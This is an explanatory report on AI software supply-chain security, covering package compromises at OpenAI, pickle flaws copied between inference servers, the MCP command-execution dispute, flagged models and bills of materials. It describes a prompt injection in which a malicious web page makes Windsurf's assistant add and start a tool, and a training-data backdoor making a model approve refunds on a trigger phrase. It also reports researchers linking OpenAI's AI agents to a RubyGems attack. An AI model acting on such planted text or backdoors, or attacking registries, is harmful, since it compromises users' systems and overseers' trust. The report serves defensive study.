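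OpenAI also controlled what the workflow could access. The job that ran Axios had access to the certificate and other material that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. LiteLLM had made a similar mistake by running a security scanner where it could access the project's publishing credentials. A separate signing job that downloads nothing from public registries would have kept the certificate away from the malware. Malware in an earlier job could still have altered an app before it was signed, but OpenAI checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes.

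OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal the certificate, because of the order in which the job ran the malicious code and loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, which seems the right decision given the uncertainty. A criminal with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI, while replacing it only required Mac users to install an update.

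OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate at once, because that could have stopped people from opening newly downloaded copies of the genuine apps. It first blocked new notarisation with the certificate and set 8 May as the date for revoking it. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of software distributed outside its store. Macs refuse by default to open apps that have not passed it, so a fake app would have faced an obstacle even before 8 May. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or misused the certificate.

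### May 2026: two devices without the new settings

Three days after that deadline, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web pages. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on 11 May, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). As in LiteLLM's October attack, the releases came through the project's own pipeline and carried its trusted identity. The malware collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to infect them.

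An outside researcher raised the alarm in less than half an hour. TanStack's creator, Tanner Linsley, acknowledged in a review that traeai reproduced as *Postmortem* that the project had no alerts of its own for suspicious releases. The attackers had accidentally broken the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice, much as a programming mistake had exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. The maintainers could not delete most of the malicious versions, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. They had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, so the malware stayed available for hours longer.

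OpenAI had no say in these decisions by TanStack and npm, and it will have none in what TanStack does next. Heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project considered barring outsiders from proposing code changes, but feared losing newcomers who might become maintainers. Registry staff may in turn have had to deal with OpenAI's AI agents, which researchers believe were behind a May attack on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

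The TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, and the theft of "limited credential material" from those repositories. The company isolated the devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It again found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, and none that anyone had misused the stolen credentials.

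After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in waiting periods for new packages, along with software to check where packages came from. Forty-one days after the malicious Axios release, the two devices did not yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the download.

Companies have good reasons to introduce such settings gradually. A waiting period can delay urgent fixes or break a project that expects the newest version of a library, and a company may want to find such problems on a few machines first. But OpenAI could choose the order of the rollout. The affected repositories contained signing certificates for its products, so the people who could open them should have been among the first to get the protection. OpenAI did not explain how it had ordered the rollout, and practical obstacles may have delayed these two devices.

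OpenAI also chose to store signing certificates in those repositories, which was harder to defend so soon after malware had come close to its Mac certificate. Employees who need to read a product's code do not ordinarily need to be able to sign it. If OpenAI had kept the certificates elsewhere, where only the signing system could access them, the same infection might have exposed only a few passwords. Instead, OpenAI had to replace certificates for several operating systems, and Mac users who had updated their apps by 8 May had to update them again by 12 June. Some businesses allow only approved Mac software, and OpenAI told them to change any rules that checked the certificate's fingerprint.

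### What rules for AI components would miss

None of the packages is an AI library. Redis-py fetches stored data, Axios sends web requests, and the compromised TanStack packages mostly help to build and navigate websites. An online shop could use all of them. A rule requiring OpenAI to vet its models, training data and machine-learning libraries would not have covered any of them.

Widening the rule to every component of the deployed product would have covered redis-py, which ran on ChatGPT's servers. It might still have missed the other two incidents, because the malicious Axios ran in a workflow that prepared apps for release and TanStack's malware ran on employees' devices. Malware in either place could threaten users without being part of the finished product, since an attacker could have used a stolen signing certificate to imitate the product.

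Watching only AI packages would also have been a poor way to detect the May attack, because they were later victims. The malware spread from TanStack to AI packages, including Mistral's and a library called guardrails-ai, according to NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*.

A rule can instead start from the system that failed. The OECD's monitor classifies the 2023 leak as an AI incident. OECD's *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023) explains that ChatGPT is an AI system and its malfunction exposed personal information, even though the malfunction was a caching bug. This is a sensible way to count harm to users, but it is of little use for near misses. In the 2026 incidents, ChatGPT itself did not malfunction and OpenAI found no sign that user data had leaked. A rule covering those incidents would have to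 include the tools that build and sign an AI product and its developers' computers, most of which run the same public code as the rest of the software industry.

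## One flaw in many products: inference servers, MCP and model files

Once the maintainers of redis-py fixed their library, OpenAI and other users could get the fix by installing the new version. Developers cannot always fix a flaw this way. A programmer may have copied the faulty code into another project, where updates to the original do not reach it. A company may have built its product on a design whose author considers it correct and will not change it. Or an application may load a trained model that a scanner has flagged, with the warning posted on a web page that the application's developer has no reason to revisit.

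### Why loading a pickle file can run code

The copied code and many of the flagged models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, such as a table of results or a trained model, and loading them later. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and these steps can include calling a named function. Python carries out the steps as it reads the file. Whoever wrote the file can therefore choose what runs on the reader's computer before the program has a finished object to inspect.

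This is harmless when programmers load files they saved themselves, but dangerous when the file comes from a stranger or arrives over a network. Other formats avoid the problem because they have no step that calls a function. JSON can hold only text, numbers and similar plain values. Safetensors, a format designed for AI models, holds their weights, which are the numbers learned in training. But PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, so many harmless models are in a format that could carry harmful code.

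### ShadowMQ: code copied between inference servers

An inference server, such as vLLM, is a program that runs a trained model and answers requests. A large model may occupy several machines that have to exchange data constantly, and many servers do this through a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version includes a convenience function that unpickles whatever arrives. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company's researchers found this function in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's set of tools for building applications on its models. The connections required no proof of identity, so anyone who could reach one could run code on the server by sending it a malicious pickle.

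Meta soon replaced pickle with JSON. The researchers then looked at other inference servers and found nearly the same code in five of them. By November 2025, when Oligo published its findings, four of the six projects had fixed the flaw.

| Server | Where its code came from, if Oligo says | Repair by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | not stated | October 2024: JSON in place of pickle |
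| vLLM | not stated | May 2025: a newer engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | not stated | May 2025: messages must carry a code calculated with a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: msgpack, another data format, in place of pickle |
| SGLang | vLLM | incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | not stated | none |

The evidence of copying is strong for SGLang and Modular. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security gives no similar evidence for NVIDIA or Microsoft, and does not show that vLLM took anything from Meta. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) names Meta's flaw as the root cause, but Meta's was only the first that Oligo found, and another project may have had the flaw earlier. Some programmers may have independently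 chosen the same convenient function, whose dangers the documentation rarely mentions.

Meta's repair could not reach the other servers in either case. If SGLang's programmers had listed vLLM as a dependency, they would have received the repaired code when they next updated it. They copied a file instead, so the installer has no record that part of SGLang came from vLLM. Services that propose updates check the names and versions in a project's dependency list, so they miss the copied file. The public notice about the flaw names vLLM, so an operator who searches for notices about SGLang will not find it.

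Someone at SGLang has to read the notice, remember where the file came from and write the fix again for code that may have changed since it was copied. The four fixes in the table all differ, which suggests that one project can reuse little of another's work. Meanwhile, attackers can read the same notice and search public code for similar lines.

A project that had copied a few functions from LiteLLM instead of installing it would have escaped both malicious releases in 2026. But a copy is in effect a small fork, and often nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

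The number of servers in danger is hard to estimate. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and an open connection may not accept pickled data, so this is not a count of vulnerable servers. SGLang lists xAI, LinkedIn and Google Cloud as adopters, but any of them may run it on a network that outsiders cannot reach. The severity of the original flaw is also unsettled, since The Hacker News gives it two scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, though four projects did change their code.

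### The MCP kit: a flaw or a feature

Developers who had copied the ZeroMQ code could fix their own copies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) posed a harder problem because the people responsible for the shared component did not accept that it had a flaw.

MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, such as databases and search engines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Developers can use official software kits, now available in ten programming languages, instead of implementing the standard themselves. A tool may run on another computer or on the same one as the application. When it runs on the same computer, a setup programmers call stdio, the application gives the kit a command that should start the tool. The kit runs the command without first checking that it starts an MCP tool. If it starts something else, the kit returns an error,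 but by then the command has run.

Suppose the company with the product-manual chatbot adds a settings page where staff can connect new tools by typing the command that starts each one. If outsiders can open the page, they can enter any command and the company's server will run it. In April 2026, OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* listed variants of this fault in more than a dozen products.

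Some of the developers had tried to block the option. Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote tools on its settings page, but its server still accepted requests for local ones. Researchers used this to run commands on Letta's production machines, according to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. In Windsurf, a coding assistant, text on a malicious web page could make the assistant add a tool to its own settings and start it without a click from the user. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers reported the same underlying problem in five more products, each time as a separate fault.

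OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimates that there are "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Others then repeated the estimate with less caution. For example, bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* refers to more than 200,000 public servers potentially exposed.

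The 150 million downloads appear to be a sum over several packages. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author offers a competing product, lists 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another MCP library, for a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on Anthropic's kit, so installing it can add to both counts. An application that never takes commands from its users isn't exposed to the settings-page attack, however often people download it.

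OX Security asked Anthropic to change the kit, and Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that local MCP servers explicitly work this way and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic itself said only "expected" on the record. The rest of its position, including the view that developers must check their own inputs, comes from OX's account. Anthropic did update its security documentation to advise using stdio with caution. The maintainers of FastMCP and of LangChain, a library for building AI applications, gave much the same answer as Anthropic.

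Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies similar reasoning to attacks between the application and the local tool. A tool that the user has started can already run code on the machine, and stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine what it starts. The policy also instructs the maintainers of each kit to check whether a reported flaw affects the kits in other languages, so that they can release the fixes together. The projects in the ShadowMQ case had no such arrangement, although it helps only once somebody accepts that there is a flaw.

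There is a good case for leaving the check to downstream developers. The kit receives a line of text and cannot distinguish one the developer wrote from one a stranger typed. The developer knows where the text came from and which tools the product needs. MCP is supposed to work with any tool, as bdtechtalks points out, so a fixed list of approved commands would shut out some legitimate ones. VentureBeat reports a more technical objection, that filtering inside the kit would either break the connection or move the malicious content one layer down.

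Flowise, a program for building AI workflows, shows why filtering is difficult. Its programmers knew of the risk, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security bypassed the filter in one step by using a permitted command to run a forbidden one, and concluded that filters in individual applications are not enough. The same result counts against one of OX's own proposals, described in CSO Online's *RCE by design*, for a filter in the kit that would block high-risk programs by default. Local tools often start through general-purpose launchers, which can usually start other programs too.

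Two of OX's other proposals are stronger because they do not require the kit to recognise a malicious command. In one, the developer lists the permitted commands in advance and users can only choose from them. In the other, the kit runs arbitrary commands only if the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. A careless developer could still set it, but developers unaware of the danger would have to consider it before doing so, and reviewers could search the code for the word. Applications that already use local tools might stop working until their developers adapted them, which is a real drawback for a widely used standard.

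OX Security expected a change to the kit to protect every downstream project instantly, but developers who have pinned the kit would not get the new version until they chose to update. Changing the kit would still take far less work than finding and correcting every exposed application. Anthropic is right that only the application's developer can decide which commands to accept, but the kit should not let developers make that decision without noticing.

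The MCP project's proposal *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* also puts the check in the application. It would require programs that install local tools with one click to show the user the exact command and get their consent. This would help someone who had followed a misleading link, but not the chatbot company with the open settings page, where the attacker would be the one giving consent. Users may also approve a command because they found the tool in an online directory, and nine of eleven directories published a harmless test entry from OX without any security review. The main changes the project listed for the July 2026 specification include tighter authorisation but no check on local commands.

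LiteLLM repaired its own gateway without waiting for a change upstream. The gateway let users add tools by supplying a command, so anyone with a valid key could run commands on the server. Since version 1.83.7, the first stable release with the repair, only administrators can reach that part of the program. LiteLLM stressed that people without a key could not have exploited the flaw. Only LiteLLM could have made this repair, because Anthropic's kit cannot identify which of a gateway's users are administrators. The repair probably does little for gateways that still accept a default master key, a mistake that Wiz's scan found to be fairly common.

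Other products were slower to get fixes. Of the ten in OX Security's published table, LiteLLM and two others had been fixed, one had added a warning, and the remaining six were listed only as reported by OX. The maintainers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned program with more than 900 copies open to the internet, took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge the report.

### Flagged models that stay in use

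Developers reuse trained models much as they reuse code. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosts more than two million, and security companies scan the files there and publish warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They took 16,977 models that a database run by the company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 and searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for the names in applications hosted on Hugging Face, and used the tags where uploaders name the model they started from.

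The scanner automatically flags a model for any of three reasons: loading the file may run code, the model's structure may contain a hidden trigger that changes its answers, or the model may perform unsafe operations while it runs. A flagged model is therefore not necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Nguyen and colleagues call some widely used models on the list "confirmed malicious artifacts", but that goes further than their evidence. They concede elsewhere that their findings depend on the reliability of automatic labels.

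The search found references to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, in public code, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. People had also fine-tuned 136 of the models (trained them further on new data) to produce 419 descendants, and 1,239 applications on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model. A model's name in a program does not prove that anyone loads the model, and some of the references are in tests. The search also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run. The totals may therefore overstate the danger in public code while understating how widely people use these models.

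One of the models labels the sentiment of a text, so a company might use it to sort favourable customer reviews from unfavourable ones. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. The scanner flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. Its name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including a plug-in for the automation platform Activepieces, and in 82 applications on Hugging Face. Five repositories publish container images, like LiteLLM's Docker image, that include the model. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which use safetensors.

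Suppose the sentiment model's author replaced the pickle file with a safetensors file. Programs that download the model by name could get the new file the next time they fetched it, unless their developers had pinned the old one. A container image with its own copy would keep the old file until someone rebuilt the image. The twenty descendants in the older format would not change, because each is a separate file that only its uploader can replace.

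Those twenty descendants are not necessarily dangerous. Someone who fine-tunes a model loads the original file, which would run any hidden code, and then saves the adjusted weights in a new file. Code hidden in the old pickle file would not ordinarily pass into the new one, although a trigger built into the model's structure could. The descendants have clearly inherited a format that can carry harmful code. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, though several had set off warnings. Across the whole study, 43 of the 419 descendants were themselves flagged.

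Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs use the flagged models. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, and replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker. They then used software to trace the marker through each program and find the most frequent patterns. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under certain practical conditions, such as whether the computer already had a copy. None of the patterns included a check of the file's fingerprint or provenance, or a step to remove unsafe content.

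The method was designed to find common patterns and could easily have missed a few careful projects, so its results are good evidence that such checks are rare, but not that nobody makes them.

A further test compared the reason for each flag with the way the program loaded the model. A match meant, for example, that the scanner had flagged a pickle file and the program used a function that would unpickle it. There were matches in 553 places. In 272 of them the loading function offered no safeguard against harmful pickle files, and in another 261 the programmer had omitted or disabled one. Some of the omissions may be harmless in practice, depending partly on which version of PyTorch is installed. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has restricted what a model file can run by default.

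In 48 places, programmers had deliberately set an option called "trust_remote_code", which allows code supplied with a downloaded model to run. A warning in an option's name evidently does not stop everyone, perhaps because people copy the whole line from a model's instructions. The "unsafe" option that OX proposes for the MCP kit may have the same problem.

Python developers can run audit tools that compare their installed libraries with lists of known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing equivalent for models. Hugging Face advises developers to pin a model to an exact version, but does not require it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing warnings when a developer downloads a model. Many AI frameworks fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so adding warnings to those functions would reach a large share of users at once. But the warnings would have to be more selective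 than the present flags. If one appeared every time an automated test fetched Hugging Face's own tiny test model, developers would soon turn the warnings off.

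## Tracing components through a stack of 48 projects

A warning about a library or a model helps only developers who know they use it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives a sense of how long a full list of components might be. It counts the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that could together form one AI system, from collecting training data to answering users.

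Cesarano and Monperrus began by listing the jobs an AI system needs software for, such as scheduling training runs, storing documents for search and keeping track of finished models. They used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if they found first-hand evidence of its use in production, such as an AI lab's engineering blog. They made sure every job had at least one project, and fixed each project at a released version so others could repeat the count.

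The 48 projects declare 4,664 dependencies. Following the dependencies of those dependencies, with the normal installer for each programming language, gave 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Reading it all at a line a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 54 years. More than half of the projects' own code, 51 million lines, does general work that any large online service needs, such as running containers and collecting logs.

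These totals give a rough size for a system that does everything with open-source software. They are not an average for AI products, because nobody has to run all 48 projects. The company with the product-manual chatbot does not train its own model, so it could leave out the training software, although whoever made its model needed something similar. A large AI lab may replace many of the projects with private code. Cesarano and Monperrus measured only one combination of projects, and choosing a different database would change the totals. They required public evidence, which probably favoured big, well-known projects.

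The count is probably too low for these projects. It covers only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++, and leaves out the graphics drivers and operating-system functions that programs call as they run. It also skips the folders where projects keep copies of other people's code.

### The chance of one harmful release

Suppose that each of the 11,508 packages had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful release in any year, and that each package's luck had no bearing on the others'. One package would get through the year safely with probability 0.99999. All of them would do so with probability 0.99999 multiplied by itself 11,508 times, which is about 0.89. The chance of at least one harmful release is therefore

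1 − (1 − 0.00001)^11,508 ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a risk that is negligible for one package can become substantial across thousands.

The 11% is only an illustration, partly because real packages share maintainers, credentials and release tools, so they are not independent. The TanStack attackers compromised 42 packages at once. If the 11,508 packages came in groups of ten that always failed together, there would be about 1,151 groups, and the chance of a harmful release somewhere would fall to about 1.1%. The developer would have fewer bad years, but they would be much worse because each failure would involve ten packages. The risk also differs between packages, since attackers prefer those with many users, and a harmful release affects only the developers who install it before someone removes it.

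### Four gaps

Installers track package names and versions, but they don't track other components of AI systems, such as trained models and search indexes, as well. Cesarano and Monperrus describe four resulting gaps, in verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means that an outsider can check whether a file is what its producer claims. With ordinary software, the outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from its public source code. If the build always gives the same result, the rebuilt file should have the same hash (the fingerprint that lock files also use) as the published one, and a mismatch suggests tampering.

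Training a model twice does not normally give the same result, partly because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of their additions can vary from run to run, and the small differences build up over millions of training steps.

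This is why a hash identifies a model but does not show how it was trained. Suppose an attacker breaks into a company's training computers and adds examples that teach the model to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. The company doesn't notice and publishes the weights with their hash. A customer whose download matches that hash has exactly the file the company published, including the hidden behaviour. Even if the customer could repeat the training without the attacker's examples, a different hash would not be evidence of the attack, because retraining a model nobody had tampered with would also produce a different hash.

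A signature has the same limits, since a compromised pipeline can sign malicious code. Cesarano and Monperrus give the March attack on LiteLLM as an example, but the October attack, six months after their paper, was the one that came through the pipeline.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much people have to take on trust. Hashes can still be used to check steps that always give the same result, such as converting a model to another format, so only the training has to be verified by other means. Special hardware could attest to which program ran, though nobody has yet made this work for the largest training runs. Repeatable training would not help most customers, because they have neither the training data nor the computers to rerun it.

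The versioning gap concerns parts that work only in certain combinations. The product-manual chatbot might search its manuals with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different models are not comparable. If the developer updates the embedding model and forgets to rebuild the stored index, the chatbot will retrieve the wrong pages. The installer will not report an error, because no dependency list records that the index works only with the model that built it.

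A lock file for the whole system could record such pairs, but a customer using a hosted model could not enforce it, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Some providers let customers request a dated version, which postpones the problem until the provider withdraws that version.

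The mismatched index would not produce an error message either. Observability is the ability to notice such a change and find its cause. In one of the paper's examples, a team rebuilds its search index, tightens a content filter and edits the model's instructions within two weeks. The answers get worse, but the monitoring screens show normal speeds and error rates. By the time users complain, the team cannot tell which change was responsible. Labelling every answer with the component versions that produced it would at least narrow down the possible causes.

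Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything that people later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The image generator Stable Diffusion had been trained on it, and other developers had built on Stable Diffusion. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody had a list of those models.

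### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations set out its basic contents in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026). Each entry gives a component's name, version, producer, licence, hash, standard identifier and dependencies. For the malicious LiteLLM package, the identifier would be "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0". The bill also records who compiled it, when, with which tool, and whether they worked from the source code or the finished program.

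Under the 2021 guidance, a software bill of materials needed to list only top-level dependencies. Under the new version, it should list all dependencies, including transitive ones, and distinguish information its authors do not have from information they are withholding. The guidance creates no legal duties, though European law requires a bill of materials for some products.

The two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is meant for a detailed account of a model's training, including the data and algorithms. But ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the format, lists the field as optional free text. A valid entry can therefore omit the training or describe it in a sentence that a program cannot easily compare with other entries.

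OWASP CycloneDX goes further on ancestry. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains how to identify a model by its exact commit on Hugging Face and list its ancestors in a "pedigree" field. A model made by merging several others can have several ancestors, each with its own bill of materials. The format can represent these connections, but developers still have to record them accurately. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore went too far when they objected, a month after the guide, that bills of materials describe single items without connecting them.

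The guide's own example shows how easily they can fall short. It describes an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.2 by the company Unsloth and names Meta's model as the ancestor. It gives no version for that model, so a reader could not tell exactly which file Unsloth started from.

Tracing a model's ancestry also depends on its author's honesty. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and even a tiny change produces an unrelated hash, so nobody can discover an undeclared parent by comparing hashes. Someone with both files could compare the weights themselves, which light fine-tuning may barely alter. Comparing weights would not work for distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights.

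The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a fuller list for AI in May, with seven groups of fields covering the bill of materials itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. Its fields include the hash of every model and dataset, the origin of the data and how it was collected. A model's ancestry has no field of its own but appears among the examples of what the model's description might contain. Agreement on these fields took years. CISA had noted in 2023 that bills of materials should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group concedes that a bill of materials does little for security until someone connects it to tools that look for known flaws.

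### Looking for LiteLLM 1.107.0

Suppose a company with 200 products needs to find every one that contains LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious version that an attacker published through the library's own pipeline. If the company has a complete, current bill of materials for each product, it can search them all for that name and version in seconds. The search also finds products whose developers never chose LiteLLM but received it with a framework for AI agents. The company can rule out any product whose bill does not list LiteLLM, which is how CISA intends people to use the lists. Without bills, staff would have to inspect all 200 products while the attacker was already trying out stolen passwords.

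The company also has to search the right bills. The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours. If a product was rebuilt at noon and again that evening, its latest bill could omit the malicious package even though the malware had already run. CISA recommends a new bill for every build, but that helps here only if the company keeps the old ones. A bill compiled from the source code may be no use, because the developer's list of dependencies might allow any recent version of LiteLLM without recording which one the installer selected.

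Copied code is harder to find because no installer records it. CISA recommends listing borrowed code as if it were a fork, which would have helped operators of SGLang discover that they were running vLLM's flawed code. But someone has to remember to record the copying. Failing to do so might not have mattered for version 1.107.0, since the malware was not in LiteLLM's genuine repository.

Omitting hosted services is a more serious problem for LiteLLM, since many organisations run it as a gateway on their own servers. The chatbot company might send its customers' questions to a supplier that uses such a gateway. The company's bill of materials could name the supplier's service, but it would list the software behind that service only if the supplier shared a bill too. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that issuing a new bill for every change could overwhelm suppliers and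 customers. A supplier could instead let customers query its current list, and keep a dated history for cases like this one.

Bills of materials may also leave out the tools that build and test a product. CISA defines a dependency as something another component needs to operate, and a library that runs only during testing may not qualify. A bill for OpenAI's Mac apps could have left out Axios for the same reason, since it ran in the workflow that signed them. The G7 list does include the tools and package managers a system uses, so a company that followed it would have a better chance of finding them.

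A bill of materials that omits a model can also omit the libraries the model needs. A model's files may include Python code that depends on other libraries, and if a product downloads an unlisted model as it runs, those libraries will be missing from the bill too. A team might also have used LiteLLM to develop the model, for example to collect training examples from several providers' models, but the finished model would contain none of LiteLLM's code. This probably matters little for version 1.107.0, because the malware stole credentials and had no reported effect on training data, but a future attack could tamper with the examples.

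Even with perfect bills, nobody could find every affected product. Companies keep their bills to themselves or share them only with customers, and nobody can search them all in one place. The chatbot company can check its own products, but LiteLLM's maintainers, who were among the first to know that the release was malicious, can only publish a warning and hope the right people read it.

### A map of organisations

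In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced connections between organisations instead of packages. They started with 36 providers of AI models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Hugging Face. For every month since November 2022, a program searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". A language model then read the news articles, press releases and company blogs twice and extracted the relationships they described. By October 2026 the collection had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. Stricter filtering, which among other things removed actors with fewer than three mentions, left 4,520 actors.

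To check the results, Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. Forty-five were correct in every detail they examined. Four had sources that were no longer available or otherwise impossible to check, and one was an established relationship recorded as proposed. This is good evidence that most of the recorded relationships are real, but the check could not measure how many are missing.

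Cen and colleagues list several reasons why some ties between companies would be missing from their data. The searches were in English, from a single location in San Francisco, and could not read pages behind paywalls. Companies do not announce all their deals, and coverage is heaviest around the 36 companies where the searches began. This uneven coverage also affects the study's main finding, that a few companies dominate. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the recorded ties, but a search that starts from 36 companies will naturally find many ties to them. The figures also count reported relationships, not money or computing power, so they do not measure the size of the concentration, though it may well be real.

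The map can help with hosted services, where bills of materials are weak. One entry records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, a dependence that files on ByteDance's computers might not have revealed. The map is less helpful for free libraries. A company that installs LiteLLM signs no deal and issues no press release, so the searches would ordinarily find nothing. The filtered map also excludes individuals, including any volunteer who maintains a library alone, so it could show that thousands of businesses rely on one cloud company but not that they rely on one person's password.

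### Components and capabilities

Neither method establishes who is able to do a particular thing with AI. A government might, for example, want to know who can use a certain downloadable model to write malicious software. Bills of materials could identify products that contain the model, but some of those products may only use it to sort customer reviews. The bills would not identify a person who keeps the model on a private computer and sells no product, or a company that has distilled the model's skills into a new model under another name. The organisational map might show who supplies the model to whom, if somebody reported it.

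Removing a component is also different from removing a capability. Once a company has replaced LiteLLM 1.107.0 and changed its passwords, the malicious code can do no more harm there. But if a company deletes a library it uses to train models, its programmers still know how the library worked and can write another or download a copy from elsewhere.

A company has good reason to keep an accurate bill of materials because it wants to find any malware in its product, but someone hiding a capability from a government has no such incentive and can leave the relevant model off any list they provide.

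## Face-swapping tools and YOLO: authors who objected to uses of their code

While a company searching its products for LiteLLM worries about what strangers have put into them, developers who publish code worry that strangers will use it in ways they would never have agreed to. A few have tried to prevent this. The developers of one face-swapping program refused to help anyone make pornography with it, and the creator of YOLO, a program that finds objects in pictures, gave up the research altogether.

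### A face-swapping project with rules

Face-swapping software is trained on pictures of two people and then puts one person's face on the other in a video. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available code for this in 2017. Reddit later banned the forum, but people copied the code to GitHub, and many open-source projects grew from it. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied one of these projects, whose leaders had rewritten the code and published a statement refusing to support non-consensual or illegal uses. The leaders were opposing the technology's main use, since a 2019 survey had found that 96% of deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people) online were non-consensual pornography.

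One of the researchers interviewed eleven members, most for about an hour, including developers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes for a living. The researcher also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub. All eleven were men who had answered an invitation that a leader posted in the chat. People who used the software for pornography had little reason to reply, so the study is better evidence of how committed members reasoned than of what users did. Even these members disagreed about consent. Some thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without asking, as long as nobody else saw it.

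The members felt that their licence left them unable to prevent misuse. The project uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence that also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same terms. "We can't do anything about that," one leader said of misuse, although the same leader had helped to choose the licence. Changing it now would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", which relied on free help.

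The GPL lets developers include a filter but guarantees users the right to remove it. The leaders had discussed a filter to recognise nudity and a watermark to identify the videos as fakes, but decided against both because anyone could delete them. One leader also feared that a filter would push people towards an unfiltered fork with no moderators or ethical guidelines.

Another member thought restrictions would still stop many people, because most of those who want this kind of pornography don't care how the software works and could not remove the restrictions. That is probably true of the typical user, but once one good programmer removes a filter and publishes the result, everyone else only has to find that fork. A filter would therefore help mainly if unfiltered copies were hard to find or soon became outdated, which the project never tested.

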